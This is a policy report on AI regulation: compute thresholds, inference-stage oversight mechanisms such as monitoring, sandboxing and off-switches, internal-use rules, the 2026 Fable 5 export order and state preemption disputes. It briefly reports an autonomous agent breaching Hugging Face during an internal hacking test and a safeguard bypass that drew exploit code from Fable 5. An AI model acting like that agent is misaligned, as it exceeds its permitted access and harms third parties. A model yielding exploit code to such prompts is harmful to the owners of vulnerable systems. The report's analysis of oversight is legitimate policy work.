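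Nobody appears to have shown that AI models cluster just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Too few models are near 10^26 for the kind of test economists used on French firms, and companies often keep their training compute secret. The Commission has better information, but developers notify it only of models that will cross 10^25. It would have to request the training records of smaller models to check whether an unusual number fall just below that threshold.

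In the American states, large companies have little reason to avoid the threshold. New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while a 10^26 run costs roughly $140 million at the prices above. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also says that major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. A developer that cut its run from 1.2 × 10^26 to 10^26 would give up a sixth of its training compute to escape duties it may already largely meet. The EU's heavier duties and fines give companies more reason to stay below 10^25, but a company that did so would now have training runs far smaller than the largest ones.

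### The debate over thresholds

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds were shortsighted. According to Ansari's inference paper, Hooker objected that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Hooker also pointed out that thresholds ignore improvements made when a model is running. This last criticism has become much stronger since OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, after Hooker had made the argument.

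Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these limits and defend a narrower use. According to Ansari, Pistillo and colleagues think thresholds are practical if regulators combine them with capability tests and monitoring after release. The Commission likewise calls training compute an imperfect proxy but argues that developers can estimate it fairly easily. They can also estimate it before training, when there is no model to test yet. A regulator can use the estimate to decide which models to test.

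This is a good argument for keeping a threshold, but not for any particular number. A threshold set too low wastes some effort on harmless models if crossing it mainly triggers a notification and further checks, and wastes more if crossing it triggers expensive duties. The EU reduces both kinds of error, because a developer can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a model that the threshold misses. The state definitions rely on training compute alone, so they don't cover an equally capable model trained with less of it.

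The California Legislature acknowledged in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. New York and Illinois have told agencies to recommend updates in annual reports, starting in 2028 and 2029. But the 10^26 figure is written into the statutes, so it may be slow to change, like the computer-speed limit that Congress set in 1997.

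The EU can move faster, because the Commission can adjust its threshold without a new Act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April, however, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments wanted one and tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

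According to Ansari's hardware paper, Erben and colleagues have proposed raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it regularly. This would exempt models that are no longer near the frontier. It would also put the threshold further above models that get their capability from inference, distillation or better algorithms. The Commission would then have to rely more on its power to designate models individually, and raising the threshold makes sense only if someone is also testing the models below it.

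### Ansari's case for rules on inference

In *Beyond Training* (September 2026), Ansari extends the criticism of thresholds, arguing that governance has to follow capability to the inference stage. Ansari gives three reasons why capability has moved there: models can reason for longer or try repeatedly, developers can build agents by connecting a model to tools and memory, and smaller models can now do on ordinary hardware what once required a data centre.

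Ansari calls the idea that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". That goes too far if it means that training no longer matters much, since inference works better with a stronger model. Existing thresholds do not count inference, but once a model crosses the EU's threshold, its developer has to keep assessing and reducing its risks for as long as the model is in use. The gap in coverage is widest for models that never cross the threshold.

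The paper sets out twenty mechanisms for governing inference. Monitoring mechanisms collect information, verification mechanisms check that it is true, and enforcement mechanisms restrict what a system can do.

| Purpose | Mechanism | What it does | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Usage accounting | Records tokens and computing per request | Deployable |
| Monitoring | Workload classification | Infers the type of work from the parts of a model in use | Near-term |
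| Monitoring | Reasoning and cache accounting | Separates thinking from answering and from reused work | Deployable |
| Monitoring | Distributed-inference monitoring | Tracks which region served a request | Deployable |
| Monitoring | Account identity and tracing | Links requests to a customer | Deployable |
| Monitoring | Power and cost monitoring | Measures the energy and cost of each request | Speculative |
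| Verification | Secure-hardware attestation | Shows that a model ran in a protected environment | Near-term |
| Verification | Zero-knowledge proofs | Prove which model gave an answer without revealing the model | Requires R&D |
| Verification | Output certificates | Tie an answer to its input, model and hardware | Requires R&D |
| Verification | Signed tool calls | Protect the record of an agent's actions | Deployable |
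| Verification | Capability-test reports | Record tests and results | Deployable |
| Verification | Source logging | Records the documents behind an answer | Deployable |
| Verification | Reasoning monitoring | Lets others inspect a model's written reasoning | Deployable |
| Enforcement | Licensing and access control | Decides which customers can use a model | Deployable |
| Enforcement | Output filtering | Blocks prohibited content | Deployable |
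| Enforcement | Location limits | Restrict where a model runs or who can reach it | Deployable |
| Enforcement | Rate limits | Cap each customer's use | Deployable |
| Enforcement | Agent permissions | Restrict the actions an agent can take | Deployable |
| Enforcement | Sandboxing | Isolates an agent's tools from other systems | Deployable |
| Enforcement | Off-switch | Suspends a customer or a model | Deployable |

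Fifteen of the twenty are "currently deployable", which means only that at least one major provider already sells or uses the underlying technology. For example, providers count tokens to bill customers, but a regulator would still need a way to check the figures. Capability-test reports are deployable only as descriptions of what a developer did, and Ansari thinks cryptographic proof of the results needs more research. "Near-term" means two to three years of further work, and "requires R&D" means roughly five to ten.

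The ratings are based on research papers and on product documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, mostly as they stood in May 2026. Such evidence can go out of date quickly. OpenAI's evaluation platform, one of the examples for capability-test reports, was due to shut down on 30 November. The ratings describe commercial services, so they are of little use for judging models that people run on their own computers.

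Ansari assigned the ratings alone, then asked a second person to rate seven of the twenty mechanisms, chosen at random. They agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two, signed tool calls and reasoning monitoring, where the second rater was more cautious. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.74 when large disagreements counted for more than small ones and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. With only seven mechanisms, one more disagreement could change either figure substantially, so the check gives modest support to the ratings.

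The paper also compares these mechanisms with the twenty in Ansari's hardware paper. Nine have a close counterpart there. For instance, a cloud provider can limit who rents its chips, much as an AI company can limit who uses its model. Three others depend on evidence from the hardware: distributed-inference monitoring, output certificates and location limits. Zero-knowledge proofs have a counterpart that applies to training and works differently, and the remaining seven have none.

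Ansari derives a "conditional substitution principle" from this comparison. For the nine mechanisms with close counterparts, a rule on training and a rule on inference give comparable coverage under two conditions. The activity must happen mainly at the stage the regulator has chosen, and developers must have limited ability to replace one stage with the other. If either condition fails, activity moves to the stage without a rule. The three mechanisms that depend on hardware then become more important, because training and inference both need chips.

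This matches the two-input example, in which a cap on training had less effect when inference was a better substitute. But Ansari does not quantify "limited", so a regulator cannot use the principle to tell when a training threshold has stopped being enough. It is also hard for both rules to meet the first condition at once, since the same activity cannot happen mainly in training and mainly in inference. The principle is more useful as a reason to find out where capability comes from before choosing which stage to regulate than as a reason to treat the stages as interchangeable.

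Regulating inference would intrude on privacy more than regulating training. A training report concerns one company's project, while records of individual requests can reveal what millions of people asked. Ansari compares such monitoring to communications surveillance and notes that it is unclear how much of it privacy law would allow. Counting tokens per customer would be less intrusive than reading requests, but would reveal less about what the customer was doing. Even so, inference may be the only stage many governments can regulate effectively, because most countries have users but no large training clusters.

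## From registration and release to internal use

Compute thresholds apply while a developer is planning or training a model. Rules on registration and release apply later, when people outside the company can use the model. A developer can satisfy these rules by keeping the model to itself. The developer's staff can still use it to write software, run experiments and build the next model.

### What triggers each rule

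China's rules apply when a company offers a service to the public. China began regulating recommendation algorithms in 2021, synthetic media in 2022 and generative AI in 2023, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. A company that launches a public chatbot has to pass the security assessment, file the model and display the filing number in the product. The Cyberspace Administration can fine, suspend or blacklist a provider that breaks the rules.

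Graylin and Rosenwasser take the 700 or more filings completed by the end of 2025 as proof that a government can review models before launch without stopping a fast-moving industry. But the total excludes models the agency turned away and doesn't reflect how long the others waited, so it is weak evidence of how tightly the requirement binds. The 2023 rules also exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a lab in Hangzhou can let its own engineers use an unfiled model indefinitely.

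In the European Union, most duties for general-purpose models depend on "placing on the market". The AI Act defines this as first supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A company can do this by putting the model in an app, offering it through an API, or publishing its weights for download.

The United States has no general federal requirement. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, 2026). Graylin and Rosenwasser describe a 30-day review of a model's cyber capabilities before release and note that the order disclaims any licensing.

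| Rule | Trigger | What the developer does | Can the government block a release under it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative-AI rules | Offering a service to the public | Passes an assessment and files the model | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Placing a model on the market | Documents the model; assesses and reduces risks if it is among the most capable | Yes, since August 2026 |
| US order of June 2026 | The developer's choice to take part | Gives agencies early access | No |
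| California's SB 53 | Making a new frontier model available to others | Publishes a report on the model | No |

### Models that stay inside the company

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began in an internal test of advanced hacking and involved an unreleased model. Rules that take effect when a model is released would not have applied to it.

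Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach might have met neither condition.

The EU's AI Act covers more internal use than the phrase "placing on the market" suggests. Ansari cites Pistillo's finding that the Act applies to internally deployed AI systems with only narrow exceptions. For example, a company that builds its own system to screen job applicants in Europe will have to meet the Act's rules for hiring tools, even if no other company uses it.

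The exceptions matter more for general-purpose models. The Act's recitals exempt a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and people's rights aren't affected. The Act also exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market. A company that uses an unreleased model to write code for its successor could try to claim either exemption. A regulator could answer that the successor is a product and that the older model was essential to making it. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out in detail how the Act's duties would apply to running a model internally.

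California's SB 53 deals with internal use explicitly. It applies to a developer that trains a large enough model, even if it never releases the model. The safety frameworks that the largest developers publish must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. These developers also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The state can fine a company for breaking its published framework, but the law gives officials no power to stop the company from using a model.

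SB 53's duty to report incidents has a gap too. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state laws generally count an event as a critical safety incident only if it causes actual harm, such as injury or property loss. The laws also count some cases in which a model deceives its developer. If an unreleased model broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the break-in might not qualify.

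### How a release gate can lengthen internal use

An agency that has to approve each release can also delay it. Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months and spends one month testing it before release. For one month in every four, the company has a better model than anyone outside. If a government review adds two months, that rises to three months in every four. If testing and review together take more than four months, the company is always at least one model ahead of its customers.

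The company's staff would have used the model even without the review, but while the review lasts, outsiders cannot study the model and the duties that begin at release have not started. The review may also free chips for research. Suppose the company owns 100,000 chips and would need 40,000 to serve the new model to customers, leaving 60,000 for research. If customers have to stay on an older model that needs only 25,000, the company can use 75,000 for research.

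However, a company that pays for its chips with customers' fees loses sales while it holds a model back, so it wants to release its best model quickly, especially if competitors are close behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), described even six weeks as a very substantial delay, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A strict gate therefore seems unlikely to make a company hold a model back for longer than it has to, and the main concern is the wait that the gate itself imposes.

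A government review that runs alongside a company's own testing delays the release only if it finishes last. In the weeks before Anthropic launched a model in June 2026, for example, it worked with the American and British governments and several private groups, which together spent thousands of hours testing the model's safeguards.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a proposed federal check would constrain companies only as much as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, allows. If CAISI had too few evaluators, it could approve models after a cursory look, which would weaken the limit, or make them wait, which would extend the period of internal use. To find out whether this happens, researchers would need the dates on which a company finished training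 each model, began using it and released it, but companies seldom publish the first two.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. The ban on access by foreign nationals applied both inside and outside the United States, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, it withdrew both models for everyone. Its older models remained available.

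The government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. With a certain kind of prompt, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor problem. In the company's tests of other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all of them could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but if it is correct, the order did little to stop this misuse, since an attacker could have got the same help from other models.

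Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique. The company reports that the classifier does so in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

On 26 June the government restored some access. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic's work with officials had "yielded significant progress" (Fortune, 2026). *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that organisations on an approved list could now use Mythos 5 without a licence, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

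The order had therefore restricted internal use as well as release, but it did so based on employees' nationality rather than what they did with the models. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading labs are foreign-born, though that figure includes naturalised citizens, whom the order did not affect. The 26 June letter let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again while the public still had no access to Fable 5.

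The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The public had been without the model for nearly three weeks, after having it for three days. DW lists three conditions in Lutnick's letter:

- Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them.
- It would work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.
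- It would report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. A letter about two models led to an arrangement that also covers models Anthropic has not yet built. The company promised to give government testers expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models.

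In June, the White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners, according to Gold in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. OpenAI objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". Gold describes the limit as a request, while Graylin and Rosenwasser describe it as an extension of the restrictions on Anthropic. The difference matters legally but perhaps less in practice, because a developer that refused a voluntary review in late June had good reason to expect a letter like the one Anthropic received.

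### Whether remote use of a model is an export

The June order used export law to limit the use of models that had not left the country. As Reddie points out, Anthropic's customers abroad send requests to a model on a remote server and receive answers, but the weights stay on that server. Export law was written for goods, software and technical information that someone transfers.

The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, which suggests that the government was relying on the concept of a "deemed export". If an American company shows controlled blueprints to a foreign engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's country. But a chatbot user sees only the model's answers and cannot work out its weights from them. The government could argue that some answers, such as working exploit code, are themselves controlled technology. That would be a reason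 to block those answers, as Anthropic's new classifier does, but a weak reason to stop foreigners from using the model for harmless tasks such as planning a holiday.

The government did not publish its legal reasoning. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent chip companies letters of this kind about particular Chinese customers. Applying one to every foreign national in the world was unprecedented, according to Just Security.

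The Commerce Department's treatment of rented chips makes the theory harder to defend. Under its November 2026 rule, a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia without a licence. If remote use of a model in Virginia is an export, remote use of chips there would seem to be one too. Anthropic complied with the order and the department lifted it within three weeks, so no court ruled on the question.

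In January 2025 the government's Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the weights of the most compute-intensive closed models, but exempted weights that a developer had published. The Trump administration never enforced it, so the control on weights was still law but had no effect when the June letter arrived. The November 2026 rule removed the control, along with a related provision on some foreign-made weights, as Holland & Knight explains.

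The US government thus dropped its general control on exporting weights five months after it had stopped foreigners from using a model whose weights stayed in the United States. If the aim is to keep control of a model, exporting weights seems the more important thing to restrict, because a company can cut off a remote user but cannot recall a copy of the weights. The repeal may change little in the short term, because developers of closed models already guard their weights closely and a licence requirement does not stop theft. The control would have most affected companies that wanted to run their best models in foreign data centres, which requires sending the weights abroad.

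### Whether users moved to open-weight models

A user who loses access to a closed model can switch to an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. On 13 June, the day after the letter, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised its borderless access. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Japan's Sakana marketed its own model as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of these moves was a coincidence.

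The advertising may well have been a response to the order, but the models were not, since nobody can train and prepare a competitive model overnight. The releases are evidence that suppliers saw an opportunity, but they do not show how many customers adopted the models.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite usage on OpenRouter, a service that directs customers' requests to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that period came before the June order, and low prices could explain much of the increase. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually ready to switch models, because the service is designed for switching.

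Anthropic's older models stayed available, and many customers had been using them until three days earlier, so going back to one would have been easier than installing a Chinese model. To measure the displacement, a researcher would need daily records from customers who used Fable 5 before the order, showing what they switched to on 13 June and whether they came back in July. The researcher would also need to compare them with similar customers who had never used Fable 5.

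The cutoff could have a longer-term effect. Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised its customers to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate. A foreign bank might keep using Claude but set up an open-weight model as a backup. If Washington cut off access again, the order would then affect the bank less. Traffic figures from June would not show this, because a backup handles few requests until someone needs it.

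### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares two of the bills before Congress in December 2026. Both would replace improvised letters with a permanent process, but they start at different layers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment.

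| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main checkpoint | Release | Internal deployment and release |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Main power | Refuse a licence to release a model | Set safety standards, block unsafe models, limit the pace of development |
| Likely way round it | Keep using the model internally | Describe internal use as training or testing |

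The MONITOR Act makes most sense if the main danger comes from users, such as criminals who ask a model to help with a cyberattack. Its trigger, a model's release, is also clear, because a release is public and hard to hide. Independent organisations can do the testing without permanent offices at each developer. The Act would do less about a model that causes harm before release, as in the Hugging Face breach. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff himself had called independent monitors within AI companies one of the most promising ideas.

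The SAFE AI Act gives more weight to dangers inside the company. CAISI could require developers to follow limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs they use, and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) says the bill would also create civil penalties, as well as emergency powers over models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

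A company could not avoid the SAFE AI Act's tests by postponing a release. But it could dispute when internal deployment begins, because developers run unfinished versions of a model throughout training, and an engineer who asks one to fix a bug might be testing it or using it. Evaluators with access to the company's systems could see what staff were doing, but an agency that waits for a release application could not. The evaluators would also need access to valuable secrets, and after years in the same office they might become reluctant to challenge the company's staff.

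Congress has not yet passed either bill. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. A company that finishes one model every four months, as in the earlier example, would finish four more in that time.

Other proposals would collect information about internal use before limiting it. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let federal evaluators ask companies how much of their AI development happens without human review, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. A June draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would make large developers publish frameworks that cover internal as well as external deployment, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. In September, a coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked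 the Senate to have models examined more before they are deployed internally or externally. California's advisers went further in November, recommending independent tests at every stage of training, development and deployment, and a power to cap the use of AI to build AI, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

These proposals only partly fit the pattern of rules following activity that earlier rules pushed elsewhere. American companies were using unreleased models internally before the government reviewed any releases, so release rules did not cause that use. The sponsors mostly cite incidents during testing and the growing use of AI in AI research. A strict release law could push more AI use inside companies and so add another reason to regulate it, but the United States has no such law yet.

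### Anthropic's November measures

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. It had also postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions). Smaller research projects continued.

On its own, a pause on general release lengthens the time when only the company and perhaps a few partners can use a model. Another of the measures partly addresses this. For 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its staff may not use the model for research on making later models more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that they can still use it for safety and security research then, once the company judges it safe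 to use internally. Anthropic describes the wait as a trial.

The wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. But two weeks is only about 12 percent of the cycle in the example of a new model every four months. During a three-month release pause, researchers could use the unreleased model for about two and a half months to improve its successor. The wait may not even be a binding limit, if Anthropic's safety checks would have kept a new model away from capabilities researchers for two weeks anyway.

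Anthropic also decides what counts as exempt safety work, and some cases are unclear. A better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning, for example, could make the model both safer and more capable. A company that restricts itself has less reason to exploit this discretion than one under a legal limit it opposes, but competition could change that.

Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. That is half to three-quarters of a four-month cycle, so the wait would be much more likely to bind. He also proposed mandatory risk assessments before a company trains a frontier model or uses it internally, and independent evaluators with "employee-like access". Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing down was not enough and called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls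 for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

A compulsory wait would be hard to enforce from outside the company. An agency can see when a company releases a model, but it would need internal records to establish when training finished and which models wrote the code for the next one. Evaluators inside the company could check those records. Without such evaluators, the agency would have to rely on the company's own account.

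## From national rules to state and local limits

Amodei's compulsory wait would need an act of Congress, and Congress has been slow to regulate frontier AI. When one level of government will not act, people who want a rule can try another level, as can people who want to remove one. The power to regulate an activity may move to another level of government even if the activity stays where it is.

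### Moving to a friendlier venue

The legal scholar Laurence Helfer described this process among international bodies in a 2004 article on intellectual property. In the 1980s, the United States and European governments wanted stronger patent rules than they could get from the UN's intellectual property agency, so they took the subject to the trade talks that later created the World Trade Organization. Developing countries disliked the result, and with their allies they raised the issue again in bodies that dealt with health, biodiversity and human rights, where they had more influence. Helfer called these moves "regime shifting". They produced competing standards that governments could bring back to the trade talks, though the existing trade rules stayed in place.

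In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found a similar pattern within the United States, which they called "venue shopping". In the 1950s, a federal commission and one congressional committee, both friendly to the industry, made most decisions about nuclear power. Opponents later found other committees, courts and state regulators that were more receptive. Talking about safety instead of cheap energy helped them, because institutions take up only the issues that seem to be their responsibility.

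When a national rule is blocked, a campaign for a state or local one can become more worthwhile. Suppose a consumer group could spend 8 on a campaign for a state law, with a 50 percent chance of success. The law would be worth 30 to the group, but nothing if Congress regulated the same subject. If the group thinks there is a 60 percent chance of that, the campaign is worth 30 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 6 on average, which is less than it costs. If the bill in Congress then stalls and the chance drops to 10 percent, the campaign is worth 30 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 13.5, and the group goes ahead.

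Seeking a limit from a state after failing to get it nationally works only if the state has the power to impose it. No state can license chip exports, for example, so a failed federal export-control bill gives nobody a reason to lobby the California legislature.

### The contest over state AI laws

The people who wanted to override state AI laws tried Congress first. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

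They then turned to the president. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

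DeSantis was right about the direct effect of the president's order. The president does not control state legislatures or attorneys general, so his order could only tell federal agencies to put pressure on them. Several California laws and the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act still came into force three weeks after the president's order, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). Governor Hochul's order on data centres in New York, by contrast, worked at once because builders need a permit from a department she controls.

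The pressure may have worked better on bills than on laws. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill that would have made large frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The sequence suggests that the letter mattered but does not prove it, since many bills die without one. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then defeated a sitting state senator in a primary and plans to bring the proposal back.

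Colorado is the clearest case of a state retreating. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to manage the risk of discrimination when they used AI for decisions about jobs, loans and other important matters. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new law drops the duties to run risk-management programmes and assess each system's impact. Companies must instead tell people when they use such a system. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the system's role, and the person can ask the company to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the decision.

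Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original act, but the legislature rewrote it before any court ruled. Colorado's attorney general had also agreed not to enforce the act, or any replacement, until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. The lawsuits probably added urgency. But Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original act in 2024, and the legislature had postponed it in 2025, before the executive order. Some narrowing was therefore likely even without federal pressure.

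On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, also voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement about AI companies that secretly distort their systems' answers for ideological ends. According to the FTC (2026), the statement would treat a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Colorado had replaced that law seven weeks before the vote. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, in comments to the agency (EFF (2026)), objected that the FTC cannot override state laws that Congress has left in place. A policy statement announces how an agency reads the law and is not a binding rule, so a court would have to accept the FTC's argument before any state law became unenforceable. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

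On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on AI tools that turn real photographs of people into sexual images, which carries penalties of up to $500,000. xAI had sued in late July, days before the ban was due to begin, arguing that the law violated freedom of speech, and the Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026), the judge's main reasons were that xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed. The decision did not settle the free-speech question or test the administration's argument that federal law overrides state AI laws.

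| Move | Effect on companies' duties by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Senate vote, July 2025 | None; state laws stayed as they were |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | None directly |
| California and Texas laws, January 2026 | New duties in force |
| White House letter to Utah, February 2026 | None; may have prevented new ones |
| Colorado's rewritten act, May 2026 | Fewer duties than the 2024 act, starting in January 2027 |
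| FTC's proposed statement, July 2026 | None |
| Minnesota's ban, August 2026 | New prohibition in force |
| FRONTIER Act, July and November 2026 | None; not yet law |

Every change to companies' legal duties listed in the table came from a state. The federal moves might still have affected companies' plans, since a firm that expects a law not to last has less reason to spend money preparing for it.

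### From a ceiling to a floor

Congress took up the issue again in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It offered federal safety rules for frontier developers in exchange for a three-year override of state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models.

It was unclear how many laws that phrase covered. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expected courts to look at what a law does and not just how it is worded. The Supreme Court had done this with California's ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the Court held that the sales ban in effect did so. By the same reasoning, a state law on how companies may offer chatbots to children could be struck down if the only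 realistic way to comply were to train the model differently.

On 16 June, 203 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the override (Axios, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026). The sponsors narrowed it in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. This version would bar states from imposing transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers to address catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The sponsors were targeting the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate the companies that deploy AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases.

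On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which federal law overrides only weaker state laws. Suppose the federal rule gave developers ten days to report an incident, while one state allowed three days and another thirty. The July version would have overridden both states' deadlines, but a floor would override only the thirty-day deadline. The comparison would be harder if a state required a faster report with less detail, because somebody would have to decide whether its law was "more protective".

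The midterm elections help explain the change. Democrats won both chambers, so Trahan no longer needs Republican votes to pass a bill in the House. But Trump can still veto a bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, as Hashim and colleagues note. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia, at a panel on 1 December, was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

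### Uniformity and state authority

Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argued at the same panel that the aim should be a consistent standard across all 50 states, not preemption "for its own sake". Schruers pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so. Differing rules also burden small companies most, and these companies may leave states where compliance is too difficult. Erin Houchin, a Republican representative who backed the June draft, added that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could make the United States fall behind China (MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*).

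CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. More than 90% of that would come from extra tax revenue, on the assumption that state laws considerably slow AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

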